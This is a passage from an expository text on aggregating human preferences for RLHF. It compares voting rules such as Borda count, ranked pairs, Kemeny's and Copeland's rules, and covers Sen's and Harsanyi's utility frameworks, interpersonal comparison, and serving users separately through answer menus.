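| Ranked pairs | B, C, A | A over B (12–11) |

Ranked pairs looks like the best rule if the aim is to overrule the smallest majority, but the developer must also justify that aim. To choose between rules on principle, the developer needs a condition to replace Arrow's independence condition.

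### Maskin's substitute leads to Borda count

Maskin's *modified independence* requires the collective ranking of x against y to stay the same if each person keeps the two in the same order, with the same number of options between them. This lets position count as evidence of how strongly people prefer one option to another, while still excluding spoilers.

His example comes from the 2016 Republican primaries. Suppose 40% of voters rank the candidates Trump, Kasich, Rubio, from first to last, 25% rank them Rubio, Kasich, Trump, and 35% rank them Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Under plurality, Trump wins with 40% of first choices, although 60% of voters prefer Kasich to him. If the 25% move Rubio to the bottom, Kasich wins. Those voters never rank Rubio between the other two, so modified independence requires the same order of Kasich and Trump in both cases. Plurality violates this condition, and in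 a variant of the example, instant runoff does too.

The condition does permit the earlier reversal among the 23 people, in which B overtook C after two of them switched from C, A, B to A, C, B. Those two no longer ranked A between C and B, which is some evidence that they cared less about the difference between C and B.

Maskin proves that Borda count is the only rule that satisfies modified independence and several milder requirements. The rule must handle every profile, treat all people alike and all alternatives alike, respond positively when an alternative rises in someone's ranking, and have no sudden jumps. Also, if separate groups arrive at the same strict ranking, its top option must come first when the groups are pooled. His proof assumes a continuum of voters, in which no individual has measurable weight. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas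 and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite groups by requiring that small changes in preferences not have excessive effects.

The number of candidates matters. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules for three candidates that satisfy modified independence and are far from Borda count. For four or more candidates, Gendler (2024), in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda*, shows that Borda count is the only rule that satisfies modified independence, equal treatment of people and of candidates, and the Pareto condition, even for a finite electorate.

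Developers arrived at Borda count through a statistical model rather than by choosing it as a voting rule, so these theorems offer a justification after the fact. That justification covers only the idealised version of RLHF, in which every pair of answers comes up equally often. It also depends on treating the number of answers ranked between two others as a sign of how strongly one is preferred to the other, which becomes doubtful when some of those answers are nearly the same.

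### Near-duplicates

A clone is a near-duplicate of an existing option. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a group choosing a restaurant. If 52% prefer the Chinese restaurant and 48% the Indian one, the Chinese restaurant wins. If someone lists its two floors as separate options, each floor gets 26% of first choices and the Indian restaurant wins under plurality. A rule is *independent of clones* if adding a near-duplicate never changes whether some other option wins. Such duplicates are rare among restaurants, but Conitzer and colleagues point out that they may be common among a chatbot's answers.

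Borda count does badly here, though it errs in the opposite direction from plurality. If the profile of 23 gains a slightly worse copy of one answer, which everybody ranks directly below the original, the original wins because it gets 23 extra points for beating the copy. With a copy of A, A wins with 43 points to C's 40. With a copy of B, B wins with 47, and with a copy of C, C wins with 48.

Modified independence cannot prevent copies of an answer from changing the result, because it allows a copy to count as one more answer ranked between two others. With four or more answers, it leads to Borda count, which violates independence of clones. A developer who wants equal treatment and the Pareto condition therefore has to choose between modified independence and independence of clones.

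Ranked pairs avoids the problem. Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule*, report that the rule is independent of clones in all but a small set of cases, and that a particular way of breaking ties removes the exceptions. In the profile of 23, B stays first whichever answer is copied. But instant runoff is also independent of clones and puts A first, so this condition does not settle the choice of rule either.

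### Young's local independence

Young's substitute, *local independence*, requires any set of consecutive options in the collective ranking to keep the same order if all other options are removed. In particular, nobody can reorder the options at the top by adding or removing options at the bottom.

The ranking B, C, A for the 23 people passes this test when majority voting decides the pair that remains after each removal. Without A, B beats C, and without B, C beats A. Removing C would put A above B, but the condition doesn't cover that pair because the two were not adjacent. Borda count's ranking C, B, A fails twice, because B beats C once A is removed and A beats B once C is removed.

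Young shows that only one rule satisfies local independence, equal treatment of people and of options, the Pareto condition, and *reinforcement*, which requires that two groups with the same collective ranking keep it when they merge. This is Kemeny's rule, which chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual pairwise preferences. The 23 people have 69 such preferences, and the ranking B, C, A contradicts 30 of them, fewer than any other. In Young's example with the three added options, Kemeny's rule ranks the serious options a, b, c with or without the additions.

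A second justification for Kemeny's rule fits the usual statistical view of RLHF. Suppose there is a correct ranking, and each person judges each pair correctly with the same probability, above one half, and independently of everything else. Kemeny's rule then picks the ranking most likely to be correct. Young argues that the rule also makes sense when people differ in their values, because it gives a kind of median of their rankings.

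Clones can still affect Kemeny's rule. If the 23 people rank four near-identical versions of A, the order B, C, A agrees with 117 of the pairwise preferences between different answers, while C, A, B agrees with 118. Adding copies of A, which had come last, therefore moves C ahead of B. Ranked pairs would keep B first, and apart from ties it also meets local independence. By Young's theorem it must then violate reinforcement, so two batches of labels could each produce the same ranking while the combined data produce a different one.

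Of these rules, ranked pairs seems the best choice for language models, because answers are likely to be repetitive when one model produces all of them. This is a judgment about which problem will be most common in practice, and a developer who cared more about strength of preference could reasonably prefer Borda count.

### Putting a rule into the training process

The simplest way to use a chosen rule is to apply it before fitting the reward model. Conitzer and colleagues propose this and call it *reinforcement learning from collective human feedback*. A jury of several people ranks the same answers to a prompt, a stated rule combines their rankings, and the developer trains the reward model on the result. If the 23 people were the jury and the rule were ranked pairs, the reward model would learn from the single ranking B, C, A. Anyone could then see which rule the developer had used. This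 method needs many more labels per prompt, and the reward model still has to generalise to answers that no jury has ranked.

Conitzer and colleagues also suggest simulating the jury. A model would learn to use what is known about a person to predict how they would rate answers, and the developer would run it for a representative sample of the population. The simulated people could choose one winning answer for the language model to imitate, choose two or three for it to present together, or vote on several candidate answers each time a user sends a prompt. All three methods depend on how well the simulation predicts the ratings of people who were never asked.

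Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, examine a smaller change, the practice of reducing several people's labels on a pair to the majority's verdict before fitting. This turns Borda count into Copeland's rule. Every win rate becomes 1 or 0, so an answer's total is the number of majority contests it wins.

If everyone gives a complete ranking, this method satisfies the Pareto condition and always puts a Condorcet winner first. It would rank Peter above Paul. But it ignores the size of each majority, so a 12–11 result counts as much as a 15–8 one, which is why the 23 people's answers tie. The Pareto and Condorcet guarantees assume that the reward model can give any answer any score, which linear reward models cannot do.

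Xiao and colleagues offer a second result to explain why RLHF works well despite its theoretical failings. Developers usually pay for only one label on each pair of answers. Every win rate in the data is then already 1 or 0, so ordinary RLHF coincides with Copeland's rule. If the labels contain a Condorcet winner, the reward model ranks it first.

The theorem guarantees only that RLHF can faithfully follow the labels a developer collected, which is much weaker than following the preferences of the population. If a pair has only one label, the "majority" for that pair is one person's opinion. Suppose a developer asks one of Condorcet's 81 voters about each pair of candidates, choosing a voter at random each time. Peter wins both his comparisons about 37% of the time, and Paul wins both of his about 42% of the time. The method would put Paul first more often than Peter, although most of the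 voters prefer Peter to Paul. If one labeller ranks all the answers to a prompt, as OpenAI's labellers did for InstructGPT, the winner in the labels is that person's favourite.

### Loss functions for other voting rules

An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, try to build the voting rule into the loss function, so that a developer can train on individual labels without combining them first. Let Δ be the reward of the answer that the labeller preferred minus the reward of the other one. Their loss for Kemeny's rule is

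$$\ell_{\text{Kemeny}} = \sigma(-\Delta/\tau),$$

where τ controls the smoothing. As τ shrinks, the loss approaches 0 when the rewards agree with the label and 1 when they contradict it. Minimising the total then means contradicting as few labels as possible, which is Kemeny's rule if every pair is equally represented. The loss for Copeland's rule is

$$\ell_{\text{Copeland}} = -\tanh\!\big[\beta\big(\sigma(\Delta/\tau) - \tfrac12\big)\big] + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\Delta^2,$$

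where β controls how sharply the loss separates wins from defeats and λ penalises large gaps between rewards. An and colleagues list these properties:

| Loss | Pareto condition | Puts a majority's first choice on top | Puts a Condorcet winner on top | Arrow's or local independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | yes | no | no | no |
| Soft Copeland | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Soft Kemeny | yes | no | yes | no |

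Two entries for Kemeny's rule need correcting. The rule always elects a Condorcet winner when there is one, so it must elect any answer that more than half of people rank first, because that answer beats every other in a majority contest. The rule also violates Arrow's independence but satisfies local independence, by Young's theorem.

More seriously, the Copeland loss can fail to give Copeland's ranking. An and colleagues prove that it gets the direction of the majority right for one pair of answers considered alone, as does the Bradley–Terry loss, but with three or more answers the pairs constrain one another. If β is large and λ small, the loss is about −1 for each label the rewards agree with and +1 for each they contradict, so minimising it gives Kemeny's ranking. If λ is large, the gaps stay small, the first term is nearly linear in Δ, and the result is Borda count. For the 23 people,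 the first setting ranks the answers B, C, A and the second ranks them C, B, A, whereas Copeland's method gives a three-way tie.

The experiments in *Differential Voting* are consistent with this. They use synthetic preferences over five, seven or nine alternatives, with one adjustable reward for each and no language model. The Copeland loss finds the Copeland winner when there is a stable majority structure, but becomes sensitive in near-ties. Kemeny's rule also elects any Condorcet winner, so success in the clearer cases doesn't distinguish the two rules. The Kemeny loss comes much closer to Kemeny's ranking than Bradley–Terry does. But its gradient fades whenever the gap between two rewards is large, even when the rewards order the pair wrongly, so a badly misranked pair gets almost no correction. A developer who wants Copeland's rule can get it more reliably by taking the majority preference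 on each pair before fitting, as Xiao and colleagues do.

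## The case for using strength of preference instead of rankings alone

Borda count, ranked pairs and Kemeny's rule all start from rankings, so none of them can distinguish a mild preference from an urgent one. Maskin defends Borda count by treating the position of a third answer as a clue to how much people care. The economists John Harsanyi and Amartya Sen wanted to use strength of preference directly. Arrow's framework doesn't let a rule depend on who would gain more from a decision, and they thought this restriction was largely responsible for his impossibility result.

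The 23 rankings from the earlier example are consistent with any of the three answers having the highest total value, depending on how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Suppose each person values their best answer at 1, their worst at 0 and the middle one at m. The totals are then 8 + 4m for A, 9 + 6m for B and 6 + 13m for C. B has the highest total if m is 0.2, and C does if m is 0.8. If m is 0.5 but the eight people who rank A first care three times as much as everybody else, A has the highest total, with 26 compared to 16.5 for C and 16 for B.

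In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) traces the ban to the 1930s. Utilitarian economists had judged policies by adding up people's gains and losses. Their successors became convinced that nobody could scientifically compare one person's satisfaction with another's. That left them with only each person's ranking, which is much like a ballot. Sen thinks ballots suit elections and committees but not judgments about welfare. If three people divide a cake and each wants more of it, two of them can always outvote the third, so every division loses to some other division. Their rankings also don't show which of them is hungry.

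### Sen's framework

In the framework Sen introduced in 1970, a profile is a list of utility functions instead of rankings, where $u_i(x)$ is the utility of alternative $x$ to person $i$. The aggregation rule takes all these utilities and returns a collective ranking. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, describe these utilities as seen through the eyes of a planner, who makes judgments about welfare and does not run a committee vote. For a shared AI system, the planner would be the developer.

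People can read more into numbers than anyone knows. For example, 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero point is a convention. To avoid this mistake, Sen specifies which changes to the numbers make no real difference and requires the collective ranking to stay the same after any of them. The rule has to ignore more changes when the planner knows less.

This table gives the main cases, assuming unrestricted domain, the collective ordering, independence and the *strong Pareto condition*. Under the strong Pareto condition, x ranks above y if x is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, and the two tie if everyone is indifferent between them. All the multipliers b are positive.

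| What the planner can compare | Changes the rule must ignore | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own levels (ordinal) | any increasing transformation, different for each person | dictatorship |
| Each person's own gains (cardinal) | $u_i \to a_i + b_i u_i$ | dictatorship |
| Gains across people | $u_i \to a_i + b\,u_i$ | the sum of utilities, given anonymity |
| Levels across people | $u_i \to \varphi(u_i)$, with one increasing φ for everyone | priority to the worst-off or to the best-off, given anonymity and separability |
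| Gains and levels across people | $u_i \to a + b\,u_i$ | the sum, priority to the worst-off, and others |

### Why ratings alone do not help

The second row is Sen's own theorem, from 1970. It matters to anyone who hopes to escape Arrow by collecting scores instead of comparisons, as some versions of RLHF do. Suppose two people, Ann and Ben, rate two answers:

| | Ann | Ben | Sum | Sum with Ben's ratings doubled |
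|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 9 | 14 |

If Ann's points can't be compared with Ben's, doubling all of Ben's ratings leaves the preferences they represent unchanged. He still prefers B, and the ratios between his gains are the same. But the sum now favours B, so adding up the ratings relied on an unjustified comparison between Ann's points and Ben's.

Other ways of combining the ratings fare no better. Independence in this framework requires the collective ranking of A and B to depend only on people's utilities for A and B. Ann's are 8 and 4. Multiplying both by 0.025 and adding 7.8 turns them into 8 and 7.9, and the rule must ignore that change. It therefore has to treat her strong preference for A exactly like a negligible one. The gap could be measured against her rating of a third answer, but independence rules that out. As d'Aspremont and Gevers show, cardinal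 utilities without comparisons between people then give the rule no more usable information than rankings do, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

A natural way to make people's ratings comparable is to stretch them all to the same range before adding them. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for engineers who automate the sharing of resources, gives an example with two people and three outcomes, using costs instead of utilities. Outcome x costs the two people 2 and 4, y costs them 4 and 2, and z costs them 3 each. Each person's costs span a range of 2, so x and y tie. If z's costs change to 1 and 8, the ranges become 3 and 6, and x beats y although the costs of x and y haven't changed. Normalising ratings therefore allows comparison between people but violates independence, because the ranking of x and y depends on z.

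Another approach weakens independence in a more controlled way. The designer picks one benchmark outcome that is worse for everyone than any real option, and ranks the options by multiplying together everyone's gains over it. This is the Nash bargaining solution. Rescaling Ben's ratings doesn't change the ranking, because it multiplies every product by the same amount. But the choice of benchmark can change the ranking. If the benchmark is worth 0 to both people, B wins by 20 to 16. If it is worth 0 to Ann and −10 to Ben, A wins by 96 to 60. Hall and colleagues suggest that engineers can often point to a natural benchmark, such as no service at all. For a language model, the obvious counterpart is a refusal to answer, but on contested requests some people would prefer a refusal to any answer, and then the method doesn't work.

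### From comparable gains to a sum

Now suppose the planner can compare gains across people, so that one point is the same size of gain for Ann as for Ben, but cannot tell which of them is better off. The ranking must then stay the same when a constant is added to all of either person's numbers. d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that ranking alternatives by the sum of utilities is the only rule that meets this requirement along with independence, the strong Pareto condition and anonymity.

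Suppose Ann's rating for A is 7 instead of 8, so that both answers total 9. Subtracting 2 from all of Ann's ratings must not change the rule's ranking. A then gives Ann 5 and Ben 2, while B gives Ann 2 and Ben 5. The two answers now differ only in who gets which number, so a rule that treats people alike must rank them equally. Raising Ann's rating for A back to 8 makes A better for her and no worse for Ben, so by the strong Pareto condition the rule must rank A above B. With two people, the same reasoning works for any pair of totals.

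Roberts (2006) reports in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that without the anonymity condition, the planner may also use a weighted sum, in which some people's gains count for more.

Sen is troubled that the sum of utilities ignores how utility is distributed. If a disability makes someone less able to turn income into well-being, a planner who maximises the total will give that person less income than others. The theorem is a weak answer to this objection because it excludes concern for the badly off by assuming that the planner cannot identify them.

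### From comparable levels to the worst-off

The opposite assumption is that the planner can tell who is worse off but not by how much. Applying the same increasing transformation to everyone's utilities must then leave the social ranking unchanged. d'Aspremont and Gevers show that *leximin* is the only rule that meets independence, the strong Pareto condition, anonymity, separability and a minimal equity condition. Leximin ranks alternatives by how well off the worst-off person is under each, whoever that is, then by the second worst-off if there is a tie, and so on. Separability means that people who are indifferent between all the alternatives have no influence on the ranking. The minimal equity condition excludes only the reverse rule, which puts the best-off first.

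In the example, leximin chooses B, whose worst-off person has 4, over A, whose worst-off person has 2. The sum chooses A.

Leximin is extreme because the rule has no information about the size of anyone's gain. Suppose a choice raises a poor person from 1 to 2 and lowers a rich one from 100 to 3. Applying the same increasing transformation to both people's numbers can turn this into a rise from 1 to 98 and a fall from 100 to 99. A rule that uses only the order of the numbers must treat the two cases alike, so if it favours the poor person in the second, as most people would, it must also do so in the first. It must favour the worst-off person even if everyone else disagrees. For a model with a billion users, the slightest preference of one user could outweigh large gains to all the others. d'Aspremont and Gevers compare this to Arrow's dictatorship, except that the power belongs to a position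 in the distribution instead of a named person.

Leximin and the sum of utilities both satisfy all of Arrow's conditions once the conditions are restated for utilities. Escaping Arrow's impossibility result requires very little comparison between people.

### When the planner can compare both

Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, notes that if each person's own gains are measurable and levels are comparable across people, gains must be comparable too. Two matching points let us convert one scale into the other, just as the freezing and boiling points of water link two thermometers. d'Aspremont and Gevers likewise considered full comparability, of both levels and gains, the only natural assumption for someone who compares people at all.

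But under full comparability, their theorems no longer single out one rule. The sum and leximin both qualify, as do compromises such as a weighted average of the mean and lowest utilities. A developer would have to choose how much extra weight to give the badly off, and people's utilities don't determine that choice.

Even this freedom does not let a planner become more averse to inequality as inequality grows. Roberts considers a planner who judges utilities of (10, 10) and (8, 14) to be equally good for society. The rule must ignore halving or doubling each number's distance from 10, so the planner must also judge (9, 12) and (6, 18) to be exactly as good as (10, 10). The philosopher Jacob Nebel objects that such requirements treat a change of units and a real change in people's lives as the same thing. Going from (8, 14) to (6, 18) could be either, and a rule might reasonably respond to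 the real change. Nebel's alternative framework can distinguish the two because it describes well-being directly instead of through numbers.

### What independence asks for now

Critics of Arrow's independence condition object that it discards evidence about how strongly people prefer one answer to another, such as where they rank a third answer. The case for dropping independence largely disappears once the input includes comparable utilities, which already measure that strength. If people come to care less about the choice between x and y, their utilities for x and y change, and independence allows the collective ranking to change too. If those utilities stay the same, it is hard to see why a third answer should affect how x and y are ranked.

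Independence of irrelevant alternatives is milder when applied to utilities instead of rankings, but it still limits what society's ranking can depend on. *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem* discusses a result that combines it with unrestricted domain and the requirement that society be indifferent between two alternatives whenever everyone is. Together, these conditions imply that the ranking of two alternatives depends only on people's utilities for them. If the alternatives are a model's answers, the truth of an answer matters only so far as it affects somebody's utility. A developer who wants truthfulness to count for its own sake would have to impose it separately, for example by removing false answers before adding up utilities.

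### Harsanyi's argument from gambles

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), Harsanyi derived a sum of individual utilities in a different way. He measured strength of preference by the risks people will take. If Ann is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, we can set A at 1, C at 0 and B at 0.7. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown that anyone whose choices between gambles meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of such numbers.

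In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves sets out the aggregation theorem with three premises. The first two are that each person's ranking of gambles and the overall, or social, ranking all meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. The third is that if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, and better for someone, it is better overall. Together, these premises imply that the overall ranking maximises a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, with positive weights.

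This follows, roughly, because the third premise makes the social value of a gamble depend only on its expected utility for each person. If a coin toss decides between two gambles, each person's expected utility is the average of their expected utilities from the two gambles. By the second premise, the social value must also be the average of the two gambles' social values. The function from individual expected utilities to social value therefore always preserves averages, so it must be a weighted sum of those utilities plus a constant.

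Anyone who values equality will want to resist one of the premises. Suppose outcome x gives Ann 1 and Ben 0, y gives Ann 0 and Ben 1, and z gives each of them 0.5. Suppose also that x and y are equally good overall. Each person is indifferent between z and a coin toss between x and y, so z must be as good as the toss. The toss is only as good as x or y. All three outcomes are therefore equally good, although only z treats Ann and Ben alike. Greaves notes that people who think equality is valuable in itself have a principled reason to reject the third premise. Others follow the economist Peter Diamond, who questioned the second premise in 1967. He held that the coin toss is better than choosing x because it gives Ben a fair chance.

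Sen and the economist John Weymark had a different objection, that Harsanyi's theorem is not about utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to maximise total well-being, but Harsanyi's utilities are derived from people's preferences between gambles and may not measure well-being. Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being, which would make them cautious about risking it. One policy gives two people well-being of 100 and 0, and another gives them 36 each. The first policy produces more total well-being (100 against 72), but the second produces a higher sum of utilities (12 against 10).

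Harsanyi replied that Sen would follow the same formula but refuse to call it utilitarian, which Harsanyi described as a "camouflage operation". Greaves defends Harsanyi better. Someone who asks for a cube "twice as big" might mean twice the side, the face area or the volume, and ordinary usage does not settle which. Greaves suggests that the meaning of "well-being" was similarly unsettled before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to give it a precise scale. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, instead answer Sen with stronger formal assumptions, which Greaves thinks are unnecessary. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that he and Sen had overlooked a feature of expected-utility theory that John Broome and Mathias Risse pointed out, but he still finds Broome and Risse's defence of Harsanyi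 inadequate on normative grounds.

A developer can mostly ignore this dispute, since anyone who accepts the three premises must maximise a weighted sum, whatever they call it. Choosing the weights is the more practical problem. Ann's and Ben's scales each have an arbitrary unit, so the theorem allows any positive weights, and different weights can favour different answers. Greaves accepts this criticism and sets it aside. But in a shared objective, the weights determine whose preferences prevail, and Harsanyi's premises don't specify them.

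### Whether one person's gain can be compared with another's

Everything beyond the second row of the table requires comparisons between people, and many economists have denied that these have any factual basis. William Stanley Jevons observed that one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another, and that if this were so in every respect, we could never find out (quoted in Levy and Peart 2016). Robbins (1932) made the best-known version of the argument in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*. In the preface to the 1935 edition, he maintained that adding or comparing different people's satisfactions involves value judgments, which lie outside positive science. Arrow went further and wrote that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning".

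Harsanyi thought that both of them exaggerated the difficulty. Someone with a spare concert ticket can try to give it to the friend who would enjoy it most. They may choose wrongly, but that doesn't make their judgment meaningless. He proposed estimating how another person would feel from their circumstances, upbringing, education and experience, assuming that the same psychological laws apply to everyone. He expected large errors when the other person's culture is very different from our own. This is a serious limitation for a model with users all over the world, because the estimates would be least reliable for the people least like the developers.

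Sen adds, following the philosopher Donald Davidson, that we could hardly understand other people's feelings without comparing them with our own. He also doubts that feelings are always the right thing to compare. People deprived for a long time may learn to want little and to take pleasure in small things, so a measure of satisfaction would understate how badly off they are. His framework works equally well with income, resources or what a person is able to do, so the developer has to decide which of these the numbers should measure.

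Robbins's position is easier to accept than Arrow's, and it gives less support to a ban on comparing satisfaction between people. He did not want economists to keep quiet about ethics. According to an article in Mises Wire, he thought we should go on making these comparisons but admit that we are assuming people have equal capacities for satisfaction. Arrow acknowledged that his own conditions are value judgments, so comparisons cannot be disqualified for being value judgments too.

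Refusing to compare the strength of different people's preferences still involves a judgment about how much each preference counts. Majority voting gives every preference the same weight, so it selects an answer that 51 people slightly prefer even if it would seriously harm the other 49. A planner who uses only the Pareto condition avoids this problem but can hardly judge anything. Such a planner could not even call the burning of Rome a loss overall if the emperor Nero enjoyed it.

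Sen uses the example of Nero to argue that rough comparisons are often enough. We can be confident that the other Romans lost more than Nero gained without knowing anyone's exact utility. Sen calls this *partial comparability*. Suppose Ann gains 4 points if the model gives A instead of B, and Ben loses 3. If one of Ben's points is worth w of Ann's, A is better whenever w is below 4/3. A developer who is confident that w lies between 0.5 and 1.25 can therefore choose A without a more precise estimate, whether the estimate comes from noisy choices or from asking people directly. If w could be anywhere between 0.5 and 2, the developer must either pick a value for w and defend it, or leave the two answers unranked and give up a complete collective ordering.

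## The case for serving each user separately

All the rules considered so far return one ranking of answers for the whole population. An election needs a single result for everyone because a city can have only one mayor. A language model answers one person at a time, so it doesn't have to give everyone the same answer. If it can give A to the people who prefer A and B to the people who prefer B, the developer may never have to decide whose preference prevails.

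We can redefine an alternative as a list of outputs, with one entry for each user. If each of the 23 people in the earlier example can get A, B or C, there are 3²³ possible lists, or about 94 billion. Three of them give everybody the same answer, and those three still form a majority cycle. But another list gives everyone their favourite: A for eight people, B for nine and C for six. If each person cares only about their own entry, which economists call having *selfish* preferences, nobody prefers any other list to this one. It is therefore Pareto-efficient, meaning that no change could help one person without hurting another. The developer can find it by asking each person for their favourite, without forming a collective ranking or comparing one person's gain with another's.

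### What happens if the developer ranks the lists

Selfish preferences exclude many profiles. For example, Ann must be indifferent between two lists that give her the same answer. Arrow's theorem assumes an unrestricted domain, so it may not hold for lists. Economists have studied the same question for private goods such as food, where each person cares only about their own share. *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains* (Le Breton and Weymark, 2002) surveys the results and finds that some version of the impossibility typically survives.

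Bordes and Le Breton (1989) proved the central theorem in *Arrovian theorems with private alternatives domains and selfish individuals*. It applies to answers as well as goods. If each user has at least four possible answers and may rank them in any way, then any rule that ranks all the lists for every profile of these rankings, and meets the Pareto condition and Arrow's independence, has a dictator.

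The proof starts with three lists of answers, where each user gets a different answer from each list. Users can rank their own answers in any order, so they can also rank the three lists in any order. Arrow's original theorem therefore applies to these lists, and one user, say Ann, dictates their ranking. Overlapping sets of three connect all the pairs of lists that differ for every user, so Ann dictates the ranking of all those pairs.

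That leaves pairs of lists, x and y, that give some users the same answer. Suppose Ann prefers x. By independence, the ranking of x and y doesn't depend on where people place a third list, so we can pick a list z that differs from both for every user and suppose that Ann ranks it between them. Ann already decides x against z and z against y, so the collective ranking puts x above z and z above y. Because the collective ranking is an ordering, it also puts x above y.

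Any list that gives Ann her favourite answer ranks above any list that doesn't, even if it leaves everyone else with their worst. The list that gives every user their favourite can still rank first. Ann controls the order of the other lists, but a developer who can give all users their favourites doesn't need to use that order.

Two results about goods show that Arrow's theorem is robust. First, his conditions still conflict when everyone has identical tastes, as long as those shared tastes could take many different forms. People with identical tastes would agree about everything if they all had to get the same answer, but with private goods they still disagree about who gets what. Users whose assistants draw on one computing budget would disagree in the same way. Second, Border found an exception in 1983 for goods that people can go entirely without. His rule for two people has no dictator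 in Arrow's sense, but one of them decides whenever both receive something. Le Breton and Weymark do not think the exception offers a satisfactory way out.

They report more mixed results for rules that only have to choose an alternative, not rank them all. Giving each user their favourite available answer works well as a choice rule, since it ignores preferences about unavailable answers and removing an answer that nobody received changes nothing. But it fails Le Breton and Weymark's version of non-dictatorship for choices, which counts someone as a dictator if whatever the rule chooses is always among that person's best available options. Every user fits that definition here, but the failure is harmless because no user ever overrules another.

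### When one user's answer affects other people

This solution needs selfish preferences, and it needs everyone's favourite to be available at the same time. Both requirements often fail.

Suppose two people apply for the same job, and each can have an assistant that writes honestly or one that exaggerates. Exaggerating helps each applicant whatever the other does, because it gives them an edge over an honest rival and keeps them level with a dishonest one. If the developer gives each applicant the assistant they would choose, both exaggerate, and both end up worse off than if neither had. The result is no longer even Pareto-efficient. The employer also loses, and it has no entry in the list because it is not a user.

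People may also care what a model tells others even when the answer doesn't affect them in practice, and Sen's liberal paradox arises from preferences like these.

Safety limits are harder to set separately for each user, because detailed instructions for spreading a pathogen endanger everybody, whoever asked for them. A strict limit on one user's account doesn't protect that user if other people can still get the instructions, so how much detail a model gives about pathogens is one decision for the whole population. People's preferences among three possible limits can form a cycle, just as they can for A, B and C.

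Practical constraints also limit the available lists. Developers usually train one set of weights for everyone, so changing the model to suit one group can also change its answers to another. A model also needs a default for people it has no information about. Before the 23 people have expressed any preference, the model has no way to distinguish them, so the developer still has to choose between A, B and C (or some random mixture). In both cases somebody misses out on their favourite, so the developer needs a way to compare imperfect lists.

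### Offering several answers

A single model can serve different people by showing each user a few answers and letting them pick. Suppose the model shows all 23 people the same two answers. If it leaves out C, six people miss their favourite. If it leaves out A, eight do, and if it leaves out B, nine do. The best pair by this count is A and B, even though C wins the Borda count and A comes last. C is the second choice of 13 people, which makes it a good compromise when everyone must get the same answer. But all 13 prefer either A or B to it, so they have no use for C when both are shown. A developer therefore can't rely on the top two answers from a collective ranking to make a good menu.

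In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) work out how much such a menu can guarantee. They compare a system that offers k answers with any competitor that offers one. The system wins if a randomly chosen user likes at least one of its k answers at least as much as the competitor's. A system that wins with probability at least f(k) on every prompt, against every competitor, has *(k, f(k))-robust alignment*. A family of systems achieves *asymptotic universal alignment* if f(k) approaches 1 as k grows.

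Even a model that picks answers uniformly at random meets this definition eventually, but it may need about as many samples as there are possible answers. Cai and Zheng prove that the best rate anyone can guarantee in general is

$$f(k) = \frac{k}{k+1},$$

which is 67% with two answers, 80% with four and 90% with nine. They also prove that an ordinary model can reach this rate. It produces one answer at a time, and the developer samples it k times.

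The proof uses a game in which k + 1 players each submit an answer, and a player's payoff is the chance that a random user prefers their answer to all the others. The game has an equilibrium in which all the players draw their answers from the same probability distribution. Their chances of winning are then equal, so each wins at most 1/(k+1) of the time. No player can do better by switching strategies in equilibrium, so if k answers are drawn from this distribution, the chance that a random user prefers a given competing answer to all k of them is at most 1/(k+1).

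Standard training can make the extra samples useless. Suppose 51% of users prefer answer X and 49% prefer Y. Nash learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model to win at least half of its comparisons with any other model, produces a model that always gives X. Even if it generates a hundred samples, they are all X, and 49% of users still prefer Y. If a model instead gives X and Y equally often and the user sees two samples, at most about 13% of users would prefer a competitor's answer to both. Cai and Zheng show that in some cases Nash learning cannot guarantee a win rate more than slightly above 50%, however many samples the developer takes. They expect ordinary RLHF to lose variety in a similar way.

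These are mathematical results, and Cai and Zheng leave experiments with language models to future work. The guarantee assumes that the user, or an automatic selector, picks the best of the k answers. Cai and Zheng acknowledge that people may not want to read a long list of answers and that selectors make mistakes. The number of answers must also be chosen before training. A system built for four answers guarantees a win rate of only 20% when the user sees one, whereas Nash learning guarantees 50%. The advantage comes from offering more answers than the competitor does. If the competitor samples ℓ answers from its own model, the best general guarantee is k/(k+ℓ), which is 50% when both offer the same number.

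The definition protects minorities less than the word "universal" suggests. With four answers, the system can leave out the favourite answer of up to 20% of people, and the definition allows these to be the same people on every prompt. The definition also covers only whether users like what they pick. Offering more answers makes it easier for someone who wants a harmful one to find it, so the developer still has to decide the shared limits in some other way.

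The developer could instead build several systems for different groups. Conitzer and colleagues distinguish forming the groups before collecting feedback, for instance by country, from forming them afterwards based on the feedback. People who feel badly served might also pool their resources and build their own system. But splitting can divide people unnecessarily, and it is impractical for a body like the US federal government, which may need one system for all its citizens. Systems with different goals could also conflict with each other.

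Splitting users into groups makes the aggregation problem smaller but doesn't remove it. If the 23 people divide by favourite answer, the members of each of the three groups share a first choice, but they may disagree on the next prompt. Only a separate system for every person avoids aggregation altogether, and Cai and Zheng consider that prohibitively expensive.

### The objection that a society has only one profile

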